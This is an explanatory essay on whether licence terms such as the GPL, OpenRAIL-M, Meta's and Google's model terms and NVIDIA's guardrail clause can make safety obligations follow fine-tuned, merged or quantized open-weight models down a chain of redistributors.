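# Can Licence Terms Make Safety Obligations Follow Modified AI Models?

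## What model licences are and what they could pass on

A model licence is a document in which the developer of an AI model sets out what other people may do with it and on what terms. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. A developer who offers a model only through a website or a paid interface can monitor its use, correct it after release and cut off people who abuse it. Developers lose that control when they publish the parameters, but some have used the licence distributed with the files to keep legal control over what happens to the model afterwards. Legal control is hardest to extend to safety behaviour, the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely, because people who modify a model can weaken that behaviour without intending to.

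### Weights and what people do to them

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the mathematical parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. A mid-sized chat model has several billion of them, and anyone with the file that stores them has the whole model. "Open-weight" is a looser standard than "open source". Developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models.

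A model's safety behaviour is stored in the same numbers as everything else it has learned, so developers can't lock it separately. Developers also add separate programs that filter requests and answers, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the weights can trivially disable these filters.

A derivative is a model made from another model. Hugging Face runs the main hub where people publish and download models. Its *Model Cards* documentation page sorts derivatives into four types: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized versions.

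Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, for instance to suit it to legal drafting or a minority language. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) explains that full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, becomes infeasible as models grow. Adapters avoid this problem by freezing the original weights and training only a small added set of numbers, often well under 1 per cent of the original count. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction ΔW = BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many.

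LoRA takes less computing power than full fine-tuning, but it can still change every weight in W, because multiplying B by A gives a full-size matrix that is added to W. A LoRA adapter is therefore as prone as full fine-tuning to overwriting what a model knew, according to *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025). Combining adapters with 4-bit compression makes it possible to fine-tune a model of 65 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, as *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) notes, so a licence may have to bind an individual enthusiast working on one machine.

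Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to have weights in the same low-error region, so a model with weights between theirs usually performs well too. Because a merged model has more than one parent, more than one licence may apply to it.

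Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages developers to publish quantized copies for users with limited compute, in separate repositories.

Modified models can themselves be modified. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family tree of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, and found 146 derivatives over five generations. Of its eighteen direct descendants, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies. Modifiers can also make a model less safe without intending to. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released.

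### Why a published model cannot be recalled

Hosting sites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse. But people who have kept copies can upload them again, and some do. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it within hours because they had missed a required toxicity test. By then several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Its users organised to save them, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

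The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 became available again in the same way. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. ABC News's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, calling this a planned retirement of unmaintained research models. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5 Archive* now offers what it describes as a hash-identical (bit-for-bit) copy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's complete download history and found that, among models created in the year to August 2025, a repository named stable-diffusion-v1-5 accounted for 2.4 per cent of downloads and an archive copy for another 1.1 per cent.

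Taking a model down may not end the permission to use it either. Microsoft withdrew its speech model VibeVoice-Large in September 2025, but the maintainer of the mirror *vibevoice-models* holds that the MIT licence still covers the released weights. The maintainer has an interest in that view, but a developer who wants terms to reach every copy would still be safer having them in place on the day of release.

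### Permission and promise

A licence is permission to do something the law would otherwise forbid. Jones (2003), in *The GPL Is a License, not a Contract*, gives the example of a fishing licence. A town allows someone to fish, and if they break the rules, they lose the licence and may be fined. A contract is an exchange of promises. If a pond owner grants access in return for half the catch and doesn't receive it, the owner can sue for the missing fish. Jones quotes Eben Moglen, then the Free Software Foundation's attorney, who regards the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known free-software licence, as pure permission. Copyright reserves copying, modifying and redistributing to the owner, so a distributor who breaks the GPL's terms loses the permission and infringes copyright.

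Not every lawyer separates licences from contracts. The TechnoLlama blog post *A licence or a contract* calls this an "artificial distinction". In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit asked whether the disputed terms were conditions or covenants. A condition limits the permission, so breaking it is copyright infringement. A covenant is a promise made alongside the permission, and breaking it supports only a claim for breach of contract. This approach seems more useful for model licences, since one licence can contain both kinds of term.

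How a developer can enforce safety duties depends heavily on whether it can use copyright or only contract. A copyright licence has force only where people need permission to use the work. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider model weights unlikely to qualify for copyright, which requires human authorship, though no precedent settles the point. If they are right, a developer has to rely on contract, which requires some form of agreement from the other party. The remedies also differ. According to Moglen, a court can award damages for copyright infringement and stop further distribution, but it cannot force the infringer to release the work on other terms. By the same reasoning, a copyright suit might stop the distribution of a model with weakened safeguards, but it would be unlikely to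 produce an order to retrain the model.

### Three families of licence

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow nearly any use, including in closed commercial products, as long as copies keep certain notices. Some developers pair a permissive licence with an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses on their website. Chae and colleagues argue that the two conflict. In their reading, Apache 2.0 does not allow limits on use, because it grants broad rights unconditionally, its list of conditions for redistribution is exhaustive, and nobody has to accept it before using the work.

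The GPL is the model for copyleft licences, which allow people to modify and redistribute a work if they release their versions under the same licence. The term comes from Richard Stallman, the founder of the GNU free-software project. Heffan (1997), an early law-review note, concluded that the GPL was enforceable and that copyleft ensures a work remains available to the public. Copyleft's purpose of keeping software free makes it harder to attach safety obligations. Chae and colleagues note that copyleft licences bar extra restrictions on later versions, so a developer cannot simply add a safety duty to the GPL.

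Behavioural-use licences use the inheritance mechanism to pass on a list of forbidden uses. The RAIL initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a Responsible AI License (RAIL) as one that restricts certain applications and requires everyone downstream to include at least the same restrictions when they pass the work on. "Open" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets recipients relicense the model and its derivatives as they choose, provided the restrictions stay. The language model BLOOM, an early case, came with prohibitions on surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), such licences express what responsible use means but are insufficient on their own to govern downstream harms.

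### Four kinds of term

A licensor could try to pass four kinds of term down the line:

- (a) a notice: whoever redistributes the model must include the licence text, a credit or a statement of changes;
- (b) a use ban: nobody may put the model or its derivatives to the listed uses;
- (c) a preservation duty: whoever modifies the model must keep its safeguards or supply equivalent ones;
- (d) a restoration duty: someone must repair safety behaviour that a modification has weakened.

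Most of the debate concerns notices and use bans. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a review of research on software licences, found that work on compliance focuses on relicensing, with some attention to notices, source disclosure and statements of changes. For AI models, the discussion has shifted to use bans. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) calls for ways to check whether people comply with them.

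Neither kind of term governs how the model itself behaves. Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model on recipes, and the result answers questions about poisons that the original refused. The fine-tuner has not used the model for anything forbidden and may have reproduced every notice. The use ban applies only to someone who later uses the model to poison someone, and that person is unlikely to read the licence carefully. A preservation duty would have required the fine-tuner to check the refusals before publishing. A restoration duty would cover damage discovered later, but it raises an awkward question that a preservation duty mostly avoids, which is whether the person who did the damage or the person who now holds the model must repair it.

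### A chain of four parties

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a chat model under a licence with a preservation duty. A hobbyist uses an adapter to fine-tune the model on role-play dialogue, merges the adapter into the weights and publishes the result. The new model refuses less often than the original, but the hobbyist never tests for that. A second person compresses the hobbyist's model to 4 bits and reposts it under a new name, leaving the licence field blank. A company finds the compressed version through a search and builds a customer-service application on it without anyone there having seen the developer's page.

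Intermediaries are common in this chain. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of them who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. One such account, lmstudio-community, received 16.4 per cent of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025, compared with DeepSeek's 9.6 per cent.

The developer's duty reaches the company only if the licence's wording extends to the company, the duty is legally binding, the company learns of it, a breach can be detected, and someone would act on a breach. If each of these five conditions held in four cases out of five, independently of the rest, the duty would reach the company about a third of the time.

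Licences differ in how they define a derivative. Chae and colleagues list possible derivatives other than fine-tuned models, including a model's outputs and new models trained on those outputs. The company's case is simpler because it has modified nothing, so a duty on "anyone who modifies the model" binds the person who compressed the model but not the company.

The company made no promise to the developer, so whether the duty legally binds the company depends first on whether copyright covers the weights. If it does, the company needs permission to copy them, and the developer can attach conditions to that permission. If it does not, the developer must show that an agreement exists. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

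Whether the company learns about the duty depends on information entered by people it doesn't know. Uploaders fill in the licence and parent-model fields on Hugging Face themselves, and *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying parentage, describes the record of who fine-tuned whom as "almost entirely on the honor system". In the invented chain, if one uploader leaves a field blank, nobody further down sees the licence.

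Breaches of some licence terms are easier to detect than others. Anyone can see that a notice is missing from a model's page, while a forbidden use may take place on a private machine. Weakened safety behaviour falls between the two, since a stranger can download the hobbyist's model and test it against the original, but cannot test a copy running inside the company. The tester also has to show that the modified model descends from the original. *modelDNA* cites at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 on signs of parentage that remain after fine-tuning, merging or quantization. Its own method is designed to treat a false accusation as a worse error than a missed match.

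*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) observes that open-source licences tend to rely on enforcement after a breach. The developer would have to pursue a hobbyist, perhaps in another country, over a model it gave away for free. Under a restoration duty, someone would also have to repair the model. The developer could publish a corrected version, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that updates to open weights work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. Publishing a corrected version would not by itself change the compressed copy or the company's application.

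## How share-alike and use restrictions are written to reach later versions

The GPL was written for software, but AI model developers now face the same problem of setting terms for someone who gets a modified copy from a stranger. Behavioural-use licences for AI models borrow part of the GPL's solution, but they differ from it in who grants permission to the next recipient and in what that recipient owes.

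### How the GPL reaches later versions

Under version 3 of the GPL, someone who modifies a program has no duties until they give someone else a copy. The preamble requires distributors to pass on the freedoms they received, make the source code available and show recipients the terms. Section 5 also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to mark it as changed and license the entire work under the GPL, including the parts they wrote. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licensing in AI projects, uses "copyleft" only for licences with this whole-work rule, because weaker share-alike licences may cover only the original files or modules.

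Under section 10, *Automatic Licensing of Downstream Recipients*, each recipient gets a licence to the original code directly from its licensors rather than from the distributor, and distributors have no duty to enforce it. Suppose A writes a program, B modifies it and C gets B's version. C's permission to use A's code comes from A. If B breaks the terms, section 8 automatically ends B's permission, but C keeps theirs as long as C complies. B can regain permission by stopping the violation, and that permission becomes permanent if the copyright holder sends no notice within 60 days of B stopping. A first-time violator who receives a notice has 30 days to fix the violation.

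Section 10 also forbids distributors to add further restrictions to the rights the GPL grants, including the right to run the program, which section 2 makes unlimited. A ban on using a model for surveillance would limit that right. Someone who merged a GPL model with a model under a behavioural-use licence would therefore have to publish the result both with the bans and without them. Under section 12, anyone who cannot satisfy both sets of obligations may not distribute the work at all. A developer could release its own model under the GPL with a use ban added, but section 7 allows recipients to remove further restrictions. A duty to keep safeguards would also be a further restriction, since it would limit the right to modify.

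The GPL also fits model weights awkwardly. Its definition of "modify" covers only copying or adapting that requires copyright permission. If copyright does not protect weights, fine-tuning may not count as modifying. Distributors must also supply source code, which the GPL defines as the preferred form of the work for making changes. For a model, that could mean the full-precision weights alone, or the training data and scripts as well. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reports no consensus on whether standard open-source licence mechanics can govern weights.

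### Earlier attempts to restrict use

Ethical limits on software are older than AI licences. The licence for JSON, a widely used data format, combined permissive terms with the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) observes that most users can probably convince themselves that they are not doing evil. It also cites proposed ethical licence terms for robots that would have required default privacy settings and a kill switch, and so would have governed how people built the product as well as how they used it.

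McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) date the proposal for behavioural-use licences in AI to 2018 in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*. Contractor and colleagues showed how to write them by turning ethical guidelines and model documentation into sample clauses. For example, the documentation for one object detector reported poor performance in bad light, so they drafted a clause barring its use in law enforcement, security and surveillance.

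Some of their samples went beyond bans and required licensees to act. One required licensees to put countermeasures in place if they discovered that they were unintentionally spreading propaganda. Another required anyone using a sentiment classifier on informal speech to add human intermediaries. The propaganda clause resembles a restoration duty because it obliges someone to act after discovering a problem. But licensees could comply by changing how they ran their service, without repairing the model.

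### OpenRAIL-M clause by clause

BigScience was a research project in which more than 1,000 volunteers trained BLOOM, according to *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023). The project published a licence for BLOOM in May 2022. In August it adapted that licence into OpenRAIL-M, which any developer can use for any model (BigScience, 2022).

Paragraph 4 of OpenRAIL-M sets four conditions for anyone who distributes the model or a derivative. They must give recipients a copy of the licence, mark any files they changed, and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. They must also include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any legal agreement that governs the model, and notify later users that the restrictions apply. The licence counts offering a model as a hosted service as distribution, so a company can't avoid these duties by keeping the weights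 on its own servers.

Attachment A lists thirteen banned uses, including breaking the law, exploiting minors, spreading false information to harm others, impersonating people without consent, giving medical advice, and generating content without disclosing that a machine produced it. Paragraph 5 forbids these uses and says that anyone who passes on the model must "require" their users to comply, but it does not specify how hard they must try.

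According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, distributors may use any licence that contains paragraph 5 and Attachment A. A company could sell a fine-tuned version under a closed commercial licence, which the GPL would not allow. It could not release that version under Apache 2.0 alone, because Apache has no use restrictions. The RAIL Initiative compares this arrangement to copyleft, but OpenRAIL-M passes on only a minimum set of restrictions and lets distributors choose the other terms.

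The "enforceable provision" requirement makes OpenRAIL-M a flow-down licence. A distributor who wrote "please respect the original restrictions" on a model's page would probably not satisfy it, since the next user would not have agreed to anything. The distributor needs an agreement with that user, and would ordinarily be the one entitled to enforce it. OpenRAIL-M has no counterpart to the GPL's automatic licence from the original licensor. Recipients should also receive a copy of the original licence, but it is unclear from the text whether the developer then licenses them directly. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), wonders how far the drafters meant to pursue unethical uses rather than express concern about them.

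The consequences of a breach are also less clear than under the GPL. OpenRAIL-M describes its copyright permission as irrevocable and has no clause that ends it when someone violates the use restrictions. The permission is "subject to" the licence's terms, so a licensor could still argue that a violator has acted outside it. BigCode, a project to build code-generating models, removed the word "irrevocable" from its later version and made compliance with the restrictions an explicit condition of the permission. OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* dates that version to May 2023.

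Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that violates the licence. Once the weights have been downloaded, the licensor has no technical means of enforcing this right. The FAQ for BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, an interim version of the licence, acknowledges that the models have no built-in mechanism for restricting them. A licensor that hosts the model itself can revoke an access key, but it could do that without paragraph 7.

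### How Llama and Gemma differ

Meta's Llama licences rely less on intermediaries. Under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), people accept the terms by clicking a button or by using or distributing any part of the model. Anyone who redistributes the model or a derivative work must include a copy of the agreement, keep an attribution notice and display "Built with Llama". They do not have to write the use restrictions into their own contracts, because the agreement incorporates Meta's acceptable use policy and Meta relies on each new user to accept the agreement by using the model.

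Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* are much closer to OpenRAIL-M. They repeat its "enforceable provision" requirement almost word for word, along with the duties to give notice, supply a copy and mark changes. They also treat use as acceptance, as Meta does, and apply to Gemma "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". Google can therefore argue that a later user is bound both through the distributor's agreement and through the user's own conduct. Users also must not "encourage or permit" anyone else to violate the terms, which could cover a distributor who knows about a recipient's misuse and does nothing.

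Google's termination clause also covers more than Meta's. If Google ends the agreement after a breach, the user must delete all copies of Gemma and its derivatives. Meta's equivalent clause covers the "Llama Materials", which Meta defines as its own model and documentation and any portion of them. A fine-tuned Llama model presumably contains such a portion, but the clause doesn't mention derivatives, and another clause gives people who modify the model ownership of their modifications.

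Google's flow-down terms now apply only to older models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the newest generation would use Apache 2.0, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported that an open model Meta released in August uses the same licence.

### What counts as a derivative

A duty on derivatives covers only what the licence treats as a derivative. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing licence obligations through chains of models, cites evidence that ordinary software and content licences often don't define this clearly enough for AI models. AI-specific licences are more explicit, but their definitions differ.

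OpenRAIL-M covers all modifications to a model, works based on it, and any other model created by transferring patterns from its weights, activations or outputs "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly". This includes distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, often using text generated by the existing model. The new model may contain none of the original's weights. Google uses nearly the same definition for Gemma, adding that outputs themselves are not derivatives.

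BigCode left out the words about performing similarly. On a literal reading, its definition covers any model created by transferring patterns from a BigCode model's output, whatever the developer's aim, so developers can't avoid the terms by denying that they were imitating the original. It could also cover developers whose training data happened to include some code written by a BigCode model, even though they may have no way of knowing that it did.

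The Llama 4 licence does not define "derivative works", and it deals with models trained on Llama's outputs through a separate naming rule. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) had prohibited people from using outputs to improve other language models. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison, shows that Llama 3.1 extended an existing naming rule to models trained on outputs. Llama 4 keeps this rule, so anyone who distributes such a model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. But a model that contains no Llama weights may not be a derivative work. In that case, the distributor need not give recipients a copy of the agreement, and Meta's use restrictions would not reach them even though the model carries the Llama name.

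None of these definitions mentions adapters or merges. A LoRA adapter published by itself contains none of the original weights, but it is useless without them, so it probably qualifies as a "work based on the Model" under OpenRAIL-M. A compliance guide from SK Telecom, a South Korean telecommunications company, lists LoRA as a form of modification under the BigScience licence. The GPL's definition is less helpful because it depends on whether making the adapter required copyright permission.

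Merges are simpler, since the result contains numbers computed from every parent's weights, but the parents' terms can be difficult to combine. Most merges use models with a common ancestor, so the parents should have inherited the same basic restrictions, but each fine-tuner may have added others. OpenRAIL-M permits additions, and Google permits them if they do not conflict with its own terms. Neither set of terms resolves a conflict between two fine-tuners' additions.

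The table gives the most natural reading of each text, assuming that the licence binds the person concerned.

| Licence | Adapter published alone | Merged model | Model trained on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU GPL, version 3 | Only if making it requires copyright permission | Yes, if copyright covers the weights | Almost certainly not |
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Probably | Yes | Yes, if meant to perform similarly |
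| BigCode OpenRAIL-M | Probably | Yes | Yes, whatever the aim |
| Meta Llama 4 | Unclear | Probably | Naming rule applies; derivative status unclear |
| Google Gemma terms | Probably | Yes | Yes, if meant to perform similarly |

Even the broadest definitions may miss some ways of building on a model. The ways Chae and colleagues list include in-context learning, where a user steers a model with examples in the prompt, and systems that coordinate several models as agents. Either method can change how a model responds without producing new weights.

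### The example chain under two licences

In the earlier example, a hobbyist's role-play model reached a company through a second person, who compressed it and left the licence field blank.

Suppose first that the developer used the GPL, and that copyright covers the weights. The hobbyist must license the new model under the GPL, mark it as changed and provide its source. The person who compresses it has the same duties, and may also have to offer the uncompressed weights if people prefer those for making changes. This person breaches the GPL by reposting the model without the licence, and so loses permission to distribute it.

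The company still gets a licence directly from the developer. It has no obligations as long as it only runs the model on its own servers, because under the GPL, letting users interact with a program over a network does not count as conveying a copy. The Affero GPL, a variant for network services, extends the source-code duty to people who modify a program and let others use it remotely, but that duty would not apply here because the company has not modified the model. If the company put the model inside a phone app, it would be distributing copies and would have to meet the licence's conditions for distribution.

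Under OpenRAIL-M, the hobbyist must provide the licence, mark the changed files, keep the notices and bind recipients to Attachment A. The second person has the same duties and breaches them by not passing on the licence or the restrictions. The company is also a distributor under this licence because it offers the model as a hosted service. It must include the restrictions in its customer terms and disclose that a machine wrote the replies. The RAIL Initiative gives a similar example, in which a company fine-tunes a model for a commercial chatbot and must carry the restrictions into its own licence.

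OpenRAIL-M requires more of the company than the GPL does, but the company is less likely to learn of these requirements because it never received the restrictions it is supposed to pass on. Under either licence, the hobbyist could have complied fully without testing whether the model still refused harmful requests.

### Why OpenRAIL does not preserve refusals

OpenRAIL-M passes its use restrictions on to later versions, but it does not require anyone to keep a model's refusals. All thirteen items in Attachment A concern what people do with the model, and paragraph 5 expressly lists fine-tuning as a permitted use. A restriction can still apply to fine-tuning when the purpose is harmful. BigCode's FAQ gives the example of someone who trains a model on malicious code so that it can generate malware. The hobbyist had no such purpose, and neither does someone who removes refusals because they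 find them annoying.

Paragraph 6 makes users "accountable" for the output they generate and its later uses. This gives the company a reason to want a model that refuses harmful requests, but it gives the hobbyist no such reason, because the hobbyist isn't generating the company's output. The company could also meet its responsibility by filtering replies or having staff review them, without restoring anything in the model.

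Paragraph 7 of BigScience's original BLOOM licence (2022) required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model", which is the closest the family came to a repair duty. OpenRAIL-M and CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the adaptation for image generators such as Stable Diffusion, had the same requirement. The RAIL Initiative explains that BigScience was thinking of critical failures, and wanted users to move to the fixed version if a model turned out to be harmful and the licensor fixed it. But some developers objected that the sentence could force users to pay for every update, even one that made the model worse. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (ScanCode LicenseDB, 2022), dated November 2022, and BigCode's licences omit the duty.

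Even if the duty had survived, it would have done little for the example chain. OpenRAIL-M defines "the Model" separately from its derivatives, so someone running the hobbyist's version probably did not have to do anything when the developer updated the original. The sentence also did not require the hobbyist to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model. If the fine-tuning had caused the fault, the developer would have had nothing to correct in the original.

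BigCode added a separate requirement that anyone who shares a modified model must keep the original documentation and provide documentation "of the same or better quality" about the changes. If the original model card reported safety tests, a strict reader could argue that the new one must report them too. But the clause requires only a description of the changes, and a modifier could satisfy even the strict reading by reporting that the model had become less safe.

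BigCode also lets distributors replace the original restrictions with "similar" ones that serve the same purpose. This makes the list easier to adapt to a new setting, which McDuff and colleagues consider appropriate in fields such as medicine. But each distributor could reword the previous one's list, so over several generations the restrictions might drift from the developer's.

The RAIL Initiative's guidance on enforcement also focuses on use. It describes a derivative published without the restrictions, a third party who reports such a derivative, and a person who uses a model for a banned purpose. It has no example of a model that kept its restrictions but lost its safety behaviour. It advises anyone who has fixed a limitation that made a particular use unsafe to ask the licensor for a separate licence. The original restrictions therefore stay the same whether a modification makes the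 model safer or more dangerous.

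## Licence clauses that require safeguards to be kept or replaced

OpenRAIL-M's use bans do not protect a model's refusals, but a few other licences regulate the safeguards themselves. The chip maker NVIDIA, which also publishes open-weight models, came closest to requiring that safeguards be kept. By January 2025 it had added a clause to its model licence that ended the rights of anyone who disabled a safety guardrail, but by the end of that year it had begun to drop the clause. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, instead requires people who run its models to filter or review the output. Meta's and Google's policies for some of their models have forbidden deliberately circumventing safety measures.

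### NVIDIA's guardrail clause from 2024 to 2026

NVIDIA introduced its Open Model License in June 2024 with the language model Nemotron-4 340B. In the text of 14 June, NVIDIA encouraged users to "take reasonable measures" against bias and harm, and prohibited illegal surveillance and other illegal uses. The text did not mention safeguards, so a developer could remove a model's refusals without losing the licence.

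The clause appears in the 6 January 2025 version of NVIDIA's licence, published with Cosmos, a family of video-generating models for robotics and similar work. Anyone who bypassed, disabled or reduced the effectiveness of a safety guardrail "contained in the Model" automatically lost all rights under the licence. NVIDIA's April 2025 revision kept this wording. Neither version made an exception for people who installed a better safeguard. The licence allowed developers to create derivatives, but the clause, taken literally, made fine-tuning risky, because even benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

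NVIDIA softened the clause on 24 October 2025, so that users lost their rights only if they weakened a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". In effect, the revised clause required users to keep guardrails or replace them with similar ones.

Less than two months later, NVIDIA published a separate licence for its Nemotron language models, dated 15 December 2025. It has no guardrail clause, and its permission is irrevocable unless the user sues over patents or copyright. NVIDIA still used the older licence when it released Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026, as VentureBeat reported. A review of the model, *Open-Source Speed Demon*, listed among its terms that users lose their rights if they remove guardrails without replacing them. NVIDIA then moved Super to the Nemotron licence. A Reddit user, JockY, in *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B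 license*, called this the removal of "rug-pull clauses" and great news for people who run models locally.

NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement of 2 April 2026 also omits the clause and makes the permission irrevocable, with the same exception for lawsuits. On 28 May the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, for future releases in four model families. One of them is Cosmos, which had earlier been released under a licence containing the guardrail clause.

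Kari Briski, NVIDIA's vice president of generative AI, said in the announcement that adopting OpenMDW would help establish "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models at scale". This reason is unrelated to guardrails, and neither the December licence nor the April agreement explains why the clause is missing. A company that wants developers to customise its models has a reason to avoid terms that they could breach by fine-tuning, but it is a guess that this motivated NVIDIA.

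The clause still applies to some older models. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page updated in August, lists at least six licences in use across the Nemotron repositories, including the Open Model License. It also reports that the repositories for Nemotron 3 Nano and Super contain no licence file, only a link to NVIDIA's website, where NVIDIA can change the terms without leaving a trace in the repository. NVIDIA's pages name three different licences for Nemotron Parse, a document-reading model, including the Open Model License, which has the guardrail clause, and the Nemotron licence, which does not. A developer would have to ask NVIDIA whether they must keep Parse's safeguards.

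### Whether trained refusals count as guardrails

The October 2025 clause defines "Guardrail" as any technical limitation, safety guardrail or associated hyperparameter (a setting such as a filter's threshold), encryption, security, digital rights management or authentication mechanism. It does not mention refusals or any other trained behaviour.

Refusals could reasonably count anyway. The licence defines "the Model" to include learnt weights and parameters, and refusals are stored in the weights, so they are literally "contained in the Model". The phrase "technical limitation" is also broad. "Reduce the efficacy of" fits refusals, which fine-tuning usually weakens by degrees, better than it fits an authentication system that either works or doesn't.

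The case against is that courts often interpret a word in a list by the words around it, and most of the others in this list describe separate mechanisms that someone could switch off. The first models released with the clause, NVIDIA's Cosmos models, also had a guardrail of that kind. NVIDIA describes it as four components: a language model that checks prompts, a list of blocked keywords, a classifier that looks for unsafe frames, and a filter that blurs faces. A user could skip all four and generate video without changing the video model's weights. NVIDIA probably wanted to stop this.

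A court might well adopt the narrower reading, because courts tend to resolve real ambiguity against the party that wrote the contract. NVIDIA could have avoided the ambiguity by adding "including trained refusals" to the definition.

On the broader reading, the clause applies regardless of intent and whether or not the modifier publishes anything. The hobbyist in the earlier example would have lost the licence as soon as the model's refusals weakened. A researcher who removed refusals on a private machine to study them would also have lost it, and both might not know they had. Unlike the GPL, NVIDIA's clause does not provide for notice or time to fix the breach.

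The effect of losing the licence is less clear. NVIDIA's text makes the permission "explicitly conditioned" on full compliance, which would help in a copyright claim, but it doesn't require a former licensee to delete anything. If NVIDIA had to rely on contract instead, it may not have much to claim, because the clause only ends permission.

### Who decides what is similar enough

NVIDIA did not specify who judges whether a new guardrail is "substantially similar", what evidence a modifier needs, or how much protection can be lost. Modifiers therefore have to judge for themselves, and NVIDIA can disagree later. Courts in Santa Clara County, California, would hear disputes over the licence under US and Delaware law, so a judge might have to compare two models' safeguards. Whether anyone can measure similarity well enough for that is a separate technical question.

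The standard requires a replacement to resemble the original safeguard and to be "appropriate for your use case", and these requirements can conflict. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing questions about lethal drug doses, because its toxicologists need the answers. A filter that let verified staff ask such questions would suit the hospital, but it would permit what the original safeguard blocked. The hospital could argue that the two safeguards are similar in purpose, and NVIDIA could reply that their effects differ. The text supports either argument, though the second requirement would be pointless if every replacement had to block the same requests.

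The replacement also doesn't have to be in the weights. The clause requires only the original guardrail to be "contained in the Model", so a separate filter would probably do. If the hobbyist published a model with weaker refusals alongside a filter program, they would have a good argument that they had complied. The next person could then download the weights and ignore the filter, probably without breaching the clause, because the licence defines "the Model" as what is shared under the agreement, and the hobbyist's filter was never part of NVIDIA's release.

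### People who receive only a derivative

Parts of the October 2025 text seem to bind everyone who uses a derivative. The opening treats any use of "any portion or element of the Model or Derivative Model" as acceptance, and section 2.1 makes derivatives subject to the agreement's terms. But section 3.3 lets people who modify the model offer "additional or different license terms" for their derivative as a whole, as long as they themselves comply with NVIDIA's conditions. NVIDIA took this language almost unchanged from Apache 2.0, where it causes little trouble because that licence contains no safety terms.

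The hobbyist could therefore publish a derivative under the MIT licence. Section 3.1 requires anyone distributing "the Model" to supply a copy of NVIDIA's agreement but does not mention derivatives, so the recipient might see only the MIT text. Unlike OpenRAIL-M, NVIDIA's agreement does not require the hobbyist to include its restrictions in the new terms.

NVIDIA could still argue that its terms govern the part of the derivative it made. The October licence reserves NVIDIA's "underlying ownership rights" and, unlike the 2026 agreement, does not list sublicensing as a permitted act. If the hobbyist cannot sublicense NVIDIA's weights, the recipient's permission to use them presumably comes from NVIDIA, with NVIDIA's conditions attached. The recipient would answer that NVIDIA expressly allowed different terms for the derivative "as a whole". Both readings are plausible, and a recipient who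 relied on the MIT licence in good faith would be an unappealing party to sue.

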